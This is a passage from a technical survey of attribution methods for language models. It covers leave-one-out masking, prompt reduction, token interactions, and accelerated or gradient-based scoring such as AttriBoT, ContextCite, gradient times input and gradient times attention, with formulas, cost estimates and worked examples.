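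Later experiments show that large language models can also keep their output after many input tokens are removed. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) removed tokens one at a time from Wikipedia sentence fragments, each time choosing a token whose absence left Pythia-6.9B's continuation unchanged. On average, they could remove 61% of the tokens. For example, the model continued "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury", and it still did so without the words "the Government for". The last token of a prompt almost always had to be kept. Five other models with 1 to 12 billion parameters gave similar results.

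Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a worked example in a prompt for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to turn programming requests into logical formulas, and a cut was acceptable only if the formulas for two test cases stayed the same. On average, 65% of the example's characters could be removed, with a range from 38% to 87%. The study used a single example, so the percentages may not hold for other prompts.

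They used delta debugging, a programming technique for finding the smallest input that triggers a bug. It tries to remove large segments before smaller ones, so it can find text that can be removed only as a group. For example, removing only the opening or closing bracket of a pair may break the output, while removing both does no harm. The final prompt is still only "1-minimal", meaning that no single remaining piece can be removed, though a combination of pieces might be.

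When reduction leaves a model's answer unchanged, the remaining words may not be the reason for that answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from three tests of how sentences relate, and one recent model, Muse Glimmer 30B, then gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items. If a model's original answer is also its default, it can stay the same after almost any words are removed. A researcher can check for this by masking the whole input and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

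### Masking spans and groups

The simplest way to handle interactions between tokens is to mask larger units. Masking a whole name removes all its pieces together, so its score doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it. Masking "not good" as a phrase gives the joint effect of the two words, which is 0.59 nats. However, a phrase's score doesn't show what each word in it does.

Interactions may matter less between sentences in a paragraph. Liu and colleagues summed the LOO scores of each paragraph's sentences and compared the sum with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. The correlation was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts. This supports using paragraph scores to find the important passages, which also saves computation. The correlation doesn't rule out interactions, because it would be just as high if every sum were twice the paragraph's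 score. The comparison also doesn't cover facts repeated in different paragraphs.

Such copies need to be masked together, even when they are in separate passages, so they must be found first. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. A model writes down the fact in the tested passage, a search collects passages that might repeat it, and the model checks each one. Masking every passage the model accepted cut the share of correct answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. Masking all the copies in the human-checked annotations cut it to 20–24%. The automatic search found only about half of the pages with copies, so an answer that survives may still depend on a copy the search missed.

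Masking every passage with a matching number or phrase removed the answers even more effectively, but it covered three times the area. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked groups. A large drop after masking a group is therefore weak evidence if the group contains a lot of unrelated text.

### Measuring the interactions

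Instead of grouping tokens, a researcher can measure their interactions directly. For a pair, this takes the four model runs in the toy tables. Qin and colleagues use the general formula for a set S of any size:

I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself, and only the tokens in T are visible. This gives the effect that the whole set adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets.

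LOO scores and Shapley values count interactions differently. Masking a token removes every interaction that includes it, so its LOO score is the sum of those interactions. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its tokens. In the AND case, the only nonzero interaction is the pair's, which is 1, so each token has a LOO score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2.

Calculating every interaction takes as much computation as calculating exact Shapley values. One of Qin and colleagues' examples is a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. The question and options have 13 words, so the calculation requires 8,192 masked inputs. Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions together reproduce the model's output on all of these inputs. This is true of any function, so it isn't evidence that the model computes with these combinations of words. Stronger evidence is that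 the largest 3–5% of the interactions reproduce the outputs with little error.

However, these large interactions are often unstable. Small formatting changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", shifted the effect of the combination "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strongest interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

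The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used for the target, such as probability or log-probability. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with neither of two words, 0.3 with only one and 0.9 with both. Each word triples the probability whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in log-probability is zero. In probability it is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

### The case for single-token scores

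LOO scoring can be defended because it measures exactly how the loss would change if one token were masked and all the others stayed. In the OR case, zero is the correct score for both tokens, since a user can remove either one without harm. It would be a mistake to remove both because both score zero, since B's score rises to 1 once A is gone. Anyone shortening a prompt should therefore recalculate the scores after each cut.

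Feng and colleagues defend the method on similar grounds. In one of their examples, the passage gives the practice sites of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word, and the model answered correctly without it. A person needs the name to know which team the question is about, but the low score correctly shows that the model didn't need it. They add that LOO scoring would miss a similar fault that appears only after several words are removed.

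Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: whether the answer requires a particular passage, whether it depends on a fact that may appear in several passages, and which copy of that fact the model used. Masking one passage tests the first, and masking every copy tests the second, but neither test can answer the third. If the answer stays the same when either of two copies is masked but changes when both are, the model could have used the first copy, the second or a mixture of the two.

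## What does exhaustive masking cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

Exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores for a prompt of N tokens take N + 1 forward passes, one on the full prompt and one with each token masked. A gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is.

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes 2PT floating-point operations (FLOPs), where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a 1,000-token prompt, one pass takes 140 trillion FLOPs, and the 1,001 passes for exact scores take about 140,000 trillion. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, but half of that goes to parameter gradients, which token scores don't need. The gradient method therefore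 takes about 280 trillion FLOPs if it skips the parameter gradients and 420 trillion if it computes them, so exact scores take about 330 to 500 times as much computation. The gradient method needs more memory than a forward pass alone, though, because it has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

A longer prompt needs more passes and makes each pass longer, so the computation needed for exact scoring grows with the square of the length. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 100 times as much computation as a 1,000-token one. The passes are independent, so a developer can run them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

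The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is to score sentences instead of tokens. In the HotpotQA sample that Liu and colleagues used, the average context had 1,249 tokens but only about 41 sentences, so exact sentence scores take about 42 passes.

### AttriBoT

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation further with the four techniques that make up AttriBoT. Suppose the context has n sentences or paragraphs, called sources, with T tokens each. Exact scoring removes each source in turn and runs the model on the remaining n − 1, which takes 2PTn(n − 1) FLOPs in total for a model with P parameters. The count excludes the pass on the full context, which the model already made when it wrote the response.

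The first technique reuses keys and values. In an autoregressive model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so removing a sentence doesn't change the keys and values before it. AttriBoT stores these from the run on the full context and recomputes only what follows the removed sentence. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. This saves nothing for the first sentence and nearly everything for the last, so in theory it halves the total computation, though the measured speed-up was about 1.6.

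Hierarchical attribution first scores whole paragraphs, then joins the highest-scoring ones into a shorter context and scores only their sentences. This relies on the 0.97 correlation, described earlier, between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores.

Proxy modeling gets the scores from a small model in the same family as the large target model. The large model writes the response, and the small one computes how masking changes the probability of that response. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

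Proxy pruning uses the small model only to choose sources, and the target model then rescores the ones that remain. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, they retained 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the target model.

In the table below, H is the number of sources per paragraph, β the share of paragraphs kept, α the share of sources kept after pruning, and P′ the size of the proxy. The example has 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, a 70-billion-parameter target, an 8-billion-parameter proxy, and α and β of 0.2.

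| Technique | Theoretical speed-up over exact scoring | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| cached keys and values | 2 | 2 |
| hierarchical attribution | H(n − 1) / [(β²H + 1)n − βH − H] | 4.5 |
| proxy model | P / P′ | 8.75 |
| proxy pruning | P(n − 1) / [(α²P + P′)n − αP − P′] | 6.6 |

In the example, hierarchical attribution takes ten passes over 45 sentences and then ten over nine, processing 540 sentences in total. Exact scoring takes 50 passes over 49 sentences, or 2,450. If the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed as the context grows, the speed-up approaches H. Pruning is slower than using the proxy alone, but the target model produces the final scores. Those scores are computed on a shortened context, so a sentence can score higher than it would in the full prompt if pruning removed another copy of its content.

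Liu and colleagues tested these techniques on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, which use Wikipedia text, and QASPER, which uses research papers on language processing. They identified the sources with unusually high exact scores and checked how close to the top each approximation ranked them. Their measure, mean average precision, is 1 when these sources fill the top places. If there are two such sources and an approximation ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, for an average of 0.75. The measure covers only high positive scores, so it doesn't show whether the approximations preserve the negative scores that point to misleading text.

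Combining the techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster, so that it ran about 30 times faster than generating the response. The rankings were still closer to the exact ones than those of earlier methods. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings on HotpotQA with the passages that human annotators had marked as important. At a speed-up of 300, the rankings agreed with the annotators only 10% less than rankings from exact scores did.

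The baselines that needed less compute did less well. One summed the attention weights on each source over all heads and layers, and another took the size of the gradient with respect to the source's embeddings. With Llama as the target, some version of AttriBoT always offered a better combination of speed and accuracy. With Qwen, the attention baseline scored about 10 points higher than it had with Llama, and no version of AttriBoT beat it on both speed and accuracy. The gradient result applies only to gradient size, which measures sensitivity to small changes in any direction. Removing a source changes the input in one particular direction, and gradient size has no sign to show whether the source helped.

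Proxy scores can also mislead when the aim is to explain the target model. A large model may have learned a fact in training that a small one can only get from the passage, so the passage scores high under the proxy but not under the target. Model family matters too, since a Mistral model was a somewhat worse proxy for Llama 70B than the smaller Llama models were.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, save passes by masking many sources at once. Their method removes each source with probability 1/2, computes the probability p of the original response, and repeats this with new random choices, 32 times in the cheapest version. It then fits a linear model:

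log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sources, vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. The logarithm on the left can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples has 98 sentences, and ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more, and often found only a few. In theory, the number of passes needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is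 the total number. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 with the same k multiplies the number of passes by only 1.5.

These weights average a source's effect over contexts in which about half of the other sources are missing, so they are not estimates of LOO scores. Two sentences that repeat the same fact can therefore both get positive weights, even though their LOO scores are zero.

This difference helps explain why the two papers rank the methods differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using question answering and news summaries. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random masks. ContextCite with 32 passes matched or beat the alternatives, including LOO scores. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy against exact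 LOO scores, and found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite with far less computation. ContextCite is the more natural choice for predicting the effect of removing many sources together, and AttriBoT for removing one.

The attention baseline was again inconsistent in the ContextCite experiments. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

ContextCite works less well on single words than on sentences. On DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic, its word scores predicted the effects of random masks less accurately, though it still matched or beat the baselines. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a response depends on more words than sentences, and words interact more strongly. They advise users to set aside some of the random masks and check whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

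Any method that scores a fixed response can also miss indirect sources. Suppose the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence stays in place while the second is scored, and the model can work out the age from it. The input passage that gives the birth date may therefore get a low score for the age. One remedy is to trace the age back to the first sentence, then trace that sentence back to the passage. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations with AI agents. With this change, ContextCite recovered 85.7% of the true sources on one model, up from 41.6%. However, each ContextCite call in that work takes 64 forward passes over the conversation.

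### Learning to predict the effects of masks

ContextCite has to fit a new model for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning how much the attention weights of each head reveal about the effects of masking. Their method, AT2, computes the score of source i as

score(i) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(i)

where h runs over all heads in all layers, and a_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ_h is learned, and it can be close to zero for heads whose attention doesn't help predict the effects of masks.

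Training used 32 random masks for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes per model. Scoring a new response then took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. Compared with ContextCite at 32 passes per response, this approach uses less total computation after about 2,000 responses.

AT2 performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each response with many masks. It consistently outperformed both the average of all attention weights and the size of the gradient, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on examples from the task itself. Raw attention weights therefore contain useful information about the effects of masking, but a researcher needs some real masking to learn which heads are informative.

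None of these methods guarantees the accuracy of its scores. Liaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for LOO scores by treating each mask as a variable that runs from 0 (visible) to 1 (hidden). They write the model's output as a Taylor series in these variables. A backward pass gives the first-order terms for all tokens at once, and the method estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of mask values. It then masks, one at a time, the tokens whose estimates are least certain. The number of model calls grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can improve on this rate.

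The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition called stability. Tests on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this condition, but that is a small model. Each call also computes higher derivatives, so it takes more compute than an ordinary pass. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used to calculate how many calls a particular prompt needs.

### When a service returns only text

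All of these methods need the probability of a given response, but most commercial services return only sampled text. For a short answer, a user can estimate the probability by counting. For example, if the earlier prompt about Anna produced "Lisbon" in 80 of 100 responses, and in 10 of 100 with the word masked, the counts would reproduce the word's LOO score of 2.08 nats. Counting fails for long responses because the same text almost never appears twice.

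Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare the meanings of long responses instead. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours, the tokens with the most similar embeddings, and sample many responses to the original and altered prompts. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, and the score is the energy distance between the two sets of responses:

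E = 2·D(X, Y) − D(X, X) − D(Y, Y)

where X and Y are the two sets and D is the average distance between a response from one set and a response from the other. If the change has no effect, responses differ as much within a set as between the sets, and E is close to zero. The method also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the token had no effect, and averages the results over several neighbours.

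This score measures the effect of replacing a token with a similar word, not the effect of removing it, and it has no sign. With three neighbours per token and 20 responses for each neighbour, a 1,000-token prompt requires 60,000 generated responses. Testing so many tokens also produces false positives, since about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant tokens would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

Rauba and colleagues compared the word rankings of seven models and found little agreement, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 (0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, but sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Repeating the analysis on a single model would show how much its ranking changes by chance.

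A user could also have an open model score the service's response, as AttriBoT does with its proxies. Liu and colleagues found high correlations between models in the same family when scoring whole sentences of the same prompts, but these may not hold for an unrelated model or for single words.

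## How does a gradient estimate the effect of a mask?

A gradient describes the effect of a slight change, while a mask hides a token completely. A multiplier m, called a gate, connects the two by scaling one component of the model, such as a token's embedding or the output of an attention head. At m = 1 the component works as usual, and at m = 0 the rest of the model receives zeros in its place. If L(m) is the loss with the gate at m and everything else unchanged, the component's leave-one-out (LOO) score is L(0) − L(1).

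If L(m) is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

L(0) − L(1) = −L′(1) + ½ L″(c)

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives and c is some point between 0 and 1. The first-order estimate is −L′(1), and the remaining term is its error. The minus sign is there because L′(1) describes turning the gate up, whereas masking turns it down.

Nobody has to build the gate. If the component's output is the vector a, the rest of the model receives m·a, so the chain rule gives

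L′(1) = a · ∂L/∂a = Σ_k a_k (∂L/∂a_k)

where k runs over the numbers in a. The forward pass computes a, and one backward pass computes ∂L/∂a for every component in the model. Each score then takes only a few multiplications and a sum. If the target is the log-probability of a response instead of a loss, the estimate loses its minus sign.

### Curvature

The estimate is exact when the loss is linear in the gate, because L″ is zero. It is too low if the loss curves upward between 0 and 1 (L″ is positive) and too high if the loss curves downward. Cross-entropy loss adds upward curvature even when the output logits change linearly.

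In the earlier prompt about Anna, masking "Lisbon" in the passage lowered the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, for a score of 2.08 nats. The log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], fell from 1.39 to −2.20. If the log-odds change linearly with the gate, their slope is 3.58, and the slope of the loss at p = 0.80 is −(1 − p) × 3.58 = −0.72. The first-order estimate is therefore 0.72 nats, about a third of the true score.

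The error grows as the model becomes more certain. If the full prompt gave the answer a probability of 0.999 and masking still lowered it to 0.10, the exact score would be 2.30 nats, but the gradient estimate would be 0.009. The loss is almost flat at the full prompt because it can hardly fall any further, so the slope there doesn't reflect how steeply the loss rises later.

The factor 1 − p is the same for every token in a prompt, so it shrinks their estimates by the same proportion and preserves their order, but it distorts comparisons between prompts. Using the log-odds as the target avoids this problem and makes the estimate exact in this example. In a real model, the log-odds also curve as the gate changes, because the gate acts through many layers of attention and other nonlinear operations.

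### The baseline

Multiplying an embedding by zero is only one way to remove a token. More generally, the gate can move the embedding x towards any chosen baseline b. The model then receives b + m(x − b), and the estimate becomes

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −(x − b) · ∂L/∂x

With b = 0, the product on the right is x · ∂L/∂x, called gradient times input. If b is the embedding of a mask token, the formula estimates the effect of substituting that token. If b is the embedding of "Madrid", it estimates the effect of changing "Lisbon" to "Madrid". All these estimates use the same gradient, so trying another baseline takes no further passes through the model.

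The choice of replacement can reverse the sign of a score. For example, suppose a token has the embedding x = (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1). Its estimated score is 0.5 compared with a vector of zeros, which means the token helps. Compared with another word whose embedding is (3, 1), its estimated score is −0.3, which means it hurts.

Gradient times input therefore estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding, with the drawbacks described earlier. It has another drawback in the many models, including Llama, that rescale each position's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Halving an embedding leaves that layer's queries, keys and values almost unchanged, but setting it to zero makes them zero too. The gradient at the full input reflects almost none of this change, so gradient times input leaves out most of the token's effect on other positions through the first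 attention layer.

Some operations don't fit the formula. Deletion moves the later tokens to new positions, which a gate on an embedding can't do. For blocked attention, the gate naturally goes on the attention weights, which the next section covers.

Gradient times input differs from the gradient norm, ‖∂L/∂x‖, an unsigned measure that Liu and colleagues compared with exact LOO scores. The norm is the rate at which the loss changes when the embedding moves in its most sensitive direction, which may not be the direction from x to b. If x is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0, 5), the norm is 5, but the estimated effect of zeroing the embedding is 0. The norm doesn't depend on the baseline, and it gives only an upper limit on the estimate's absolute value, which is ‖x − b‖ times the norm.

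### From pruning to attention heads

The method comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network to make it smaller or easier to understand. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1989) defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit, which is a LOO score for units instead of tokens. Calculating this exactly for n units and p training patterns takes about n × p runs. Mozer and Smolensky instead put a coefficient on each unit's output and estimated the relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. The coefficient stays at 1, so they described it as a notational convenience.

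One test network in the paper had four inputs, and the first alone determined the correct answer. Two of the others were partly correlated with it. The connection weights followed these correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so three inputs appeared to matter. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. The exact relevance also singled out the first input, but its value was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate. The paper doesn't state which error measure the exact figures use, so part of the gap may be a difference of scale.

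Mozer and Smolensky also encountered the flat loss seen in the "Lisbon" example, because they trained their networks on squared error, whose slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. In another network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and a second handled the exception. The squared-error estimate was slightly higher for the exception unit (0.033) than for the rule unit (0.029), because the network had learned the other 15 cases so well that their slopes had nearly vanished. With absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink this way, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

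*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) scores single weights in a network to decide which to delete. Once training has converged, the average slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero, so the first-order term vanishes. The paper therefore uses the second-order term and scores a weight u as ½hu², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The full set of second derivatives includes one for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for the paper's network of some 2,600 parameters, so the method ignores the terms that involve two different weights.

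In their network, which read handwritten digits, the predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. The two then diverged, partly because the neglected interactions between pairs of parameters mattered more as deletions accumulated, and partly because they were now deleting larger weights, which made the terms beyond the second order larger. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) included the interactions and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

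The argument about converged training also applies to the average first-order score of a larger component, such as an attention head. Scaling the head's output has the same effect as scaling the weights that carry this output onwards, so if the average slope is zero for those weights, it is also zero for the head's gate. The slopes on individual examples are generally not zero, but they cancel in the average because the head helps on some examples and hurts on others. A score for a token in one prompt avoids this problem because it isn't averaged over the training data.

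An average over many examples can still give a useful score if it ignores the signs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored attention heads this way:

I_h = E_x | Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x) |

where Att_h(x) is the output of head h on example x, and E_x is the average over examples. Inside the bars is the product of activation and gradient from the gate derivation. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it large positive and negative values would cancel. They note that their score is equivalent to one that Molchanov and colleagues (2017) had derived from a Taylor expansion in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, a study of image models. Like the absolute scores of prompt words described earlier, it shows how strongly the output depends on a head but not whether the head helps.

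Michel and colleagues studied a translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer and a BERT model, trained to judge how two sentences relate, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers. They first removed one head at a time and measured the effect directly. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of these improved it.

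They then ranked all the heads by I_h and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. Removing 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's did no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. On a sentiment task, BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads.

When Michel and colleagues removed heads in the order of their directly measured effects, performance fell faster than when they used the gradient score. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) also found that a head's measured effect on accuracy was a poor guide to pruning, and that the first-order score did about as well as the paper's own more elaborate score. The gradient score can outperform the direct measurement because the two rankings were based on different quantities. The direct measurement was the change in overall accuracy or translation quality, in which helpful and harmful effects cancel.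 Accuracy also stays the same unless an answer flips. The gradient score averaged the estimated size of the effect on each example's loss, and Michel and colleagues rescaled it within each layer. A fair test of the approximation would compare I_h with the average absolute change in loss when a head is masked.

In very large models, the exact calculation may not be practical. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed each of the 64 feed-forward blocks in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model, one at a time to measure its effect. They judged this infeasible for the model's 4,608 attention heads, so they used Michel and colleagues' score instead. Average accuracy over 14 tasks changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

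A high percentage alone doesn't validate the score, because a model with many redundant heads might also work well after random removal. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, using a small transformer with 48 heads that classifies rows of tables. They removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads on each of 40 datasets, which gave 160 comparisons. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first worked best in 116 of them, random removal in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first in 11, so the scores are informative but don't always beat random choice.

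These scores depend only on a head's output and how the loss responds to it. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head that focuses on one token and a head that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores if their outputs are similar.

### Scoring visual tokens in Photon

*Photon* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimate to tokens instead of heads. The paper's model, also called Photon, answers questions about three-dimensional medical scans. The model it builds on uses about 7,000 visual tokens per scan, each representing a small block of the image. Photon drops most of its visual tokens partway through its layers. Ordinary training can't pass a gradient through the all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop a token, so training the model to choose which tokens to keep requires another signal.

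The method treats removing a token as setting its hidden state T, its vector at a given layer, to zero. A first-order expansion then gives a change in loss of about −T · ∂L/∂T, which is the gate estimate with b = 0. During training, the method standardises the product T · ∂L/∂T across the tokens in a scan and uses it to adjust each token's probability of being kept. When answering a question, the trained model chooses tokens by how well they match the question, using a threshold learned in training, and doesn't compute gradients.

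The derivation's baseline is a zeroed hidden state, which doesn't match what Photon does. A position with a zeroed hidden state can still draw attention from later positions, but Photon removes a dropped token altogether, including its position and its stored keys and values. It is also unclear how the sign of the product affects whether a token is kept. By the expansion, removing a token with a positive product would lower the loss. Fang and colleagues write that tokens with stronger scores move towards being kept, but they don't specify whether the function that converts products into keeping tendencies increases or decreases. If it increases, training favours tokens that the estimate marks as harmful.

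Photon kept an average of about 390 tokens per scan in training. On the three tasks scored by accuracy, it beat the base model trained with all its tokens by 1 to 5 percentage points. Removing both the token-selection mechanism and the gradient signal lowered accuracy on one of these tasks from 52.9% to 49.6%. Because the test removed them together, it doesn't isolate the contribution of the first-order scores.

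### Starting from the masked end

The gate can also start at 0. *TABES* (Saini, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this for masked diffusion models. At each step, these models commonly fill the mask where their prediction is most confident. *TABES* instead favors the position that would most reduce uncertainty about the others. Its target is H, the total entropy of the model's predictions at the remaining masks, where higher entropy means more uncertainty.

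For each masked position, the gate moves the input from the mask embedding e_mask towards ē, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the model's current predictions for that position. The estimated fall in entropy is

score = −(ē − e_mask) · ∂H/∂e

with the gradient taken at the mask embedding. One backward pass scores all the candidate positions.

Saini and colleagues also bound the error. If the second derivative along the path never exceeds M in magnitude, the estimate is off by at most M/2, and two positions are sure to be ranked correctly if their estimates differ by more than M. The same reasoning applies to a gate that starts at 1. In the "Lisbon" example, M is 3.21 nats, so the error can be at most 1.61 nats, and the actual error is 1.36. The bound guarantees the order of two tokens only if their estimates differ by more than 3.21 nats, which is more than the whole effect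 of masking "Lisbon".

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 68.3% with the confidence rule to 73.9%, and the evaluation took about 10% longer. LookUM, which tests choices by running the model further, reached 72.7%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, LookUM did slightly better than the gradient method. Saini and colleagues caution that a first-order estimate may predict less well for code, where small changes can have abrupt effects. All these figures measure answer quality, and the method can improve the filling order without estimating entropy accurately.

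Estimates from the two ends can disagree for two reasons. One is curvature, since the slope at m = 0 may differ from the slope at m = 1. In the invented prompt, with the log-odds again changing linearly, the results are:

| Probability with "Lisbon" visible | Probability with "Lisbon" masked | Exact score | Estimate from the full input | Estimate from the masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 3.23 |
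| 0.999 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.009 | 8.19 |

A gradient estimates the effect of a mask from the slope of the loss at either the original or the masked input. The loss is steep where the model is wrong and flat where it is right, so the estimate is too large if the gradient is taken at an input the model gets wrong, and too small if it is taken at one the model gets right.

The other reason is the state of the remaining tokens. In the two toy cases, tokens A and B lower the loss by 1, either when at least one is visible (OR) or only when both are (AND). With gates a and b, the benefit is a + b − ab in the OR case and ab in the AND case. Both formulas are linear in a when b is fixed, so curvature does not affect the estimate for A. With both tokens visible, the slope for A is the benefit lost by removing A, which is 0 in the OR case and 1 in the AND case, matching its LOO scores. With both tokens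 masked, the slope is the benefit gained by adding A, which is 1 in the OR case and 0 in the AND case.

For a finished prompt, the slope at the masked end is of little use, because finding it takes a run with the token masked, and that run already gives L(0), the only missing part of the exact score. A diffusion model starts with its unfilled positions masked, so a single backward pass gives the slopes for all of them, whereas testing each position directly would take a separate run.

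## What does gradient times attention measure?

Gradient times attention gives a first-order estimate of the effect of blocking a single attention edge. Suppose position i reads from position j with weight A_ij in one head. Setting A_ij to zero stops i from reading from j in that head. If a gate multiplies the weight, the derivative of the loss L with respect to the gate, taken at a gate value of 1, is A_ij · ∂L/∂A_ij, which is gradient times attention. Reversing its sign gives the estimated rise in loss when the weight falls to zero.

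Researchers usually combine the heads of a layer:

I_l = | Σ_h A_{h,l} ⊙ ∂L/∂A_{h,l} |

where A_{h,l} is the matrix of attention weights in head h of layer l, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute value of each entry. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, popularised this formula in a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

They describe entry (i, j) as the significance of the information flow from word j to word i. More precisely, it estimates how much the loss would rise or fall if position i stopped attending to position j in every head of layer l. It doesn't measure how much information passes between them, so the entry is close to zero if position i receives a lot of information from position j but the target doesn't depend on it.

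### Computing the scores

For a prompt of N tokens, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and keep the N × N matrix of attention weights from every head.
2. Compute the loss on the chosen target.
3. Run a backward pass and keep the gradient of the loss with respect to each matrix.
4. Multiply each matrix by its gradient entry by entry, add up the heads in each layer, and take absolute values.

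The method takes little compute, but its matrices take a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 matrices. With a 1,000-token prompt and two bytes per entry, the weights take about 2 GB and their gradients another 2 GB. With 10,000 tokens, the total is about 410 GB. Fast attention software avoids storing these matrices, so a researcher following the steps above has to switch it off. Memory limits other attribution methods too. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a baseline method ran out of memory on long reasoning traces.

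There is a way to use less memory. The output of a head at position i is o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is the value at position j, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂A_ij = v_j · ∂L/∂o_i

The backward pass already computes ∂L/∂o_i. When it reaches a layer, the software can recompute one head's attention weights from the stored queries and keys and multiply them by these gradients. It then adds the products to a running total for each token and discards the weight matrix, which takes only about 200 MB at 10,000 tokens.

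### Zeroing a weight and masking a position

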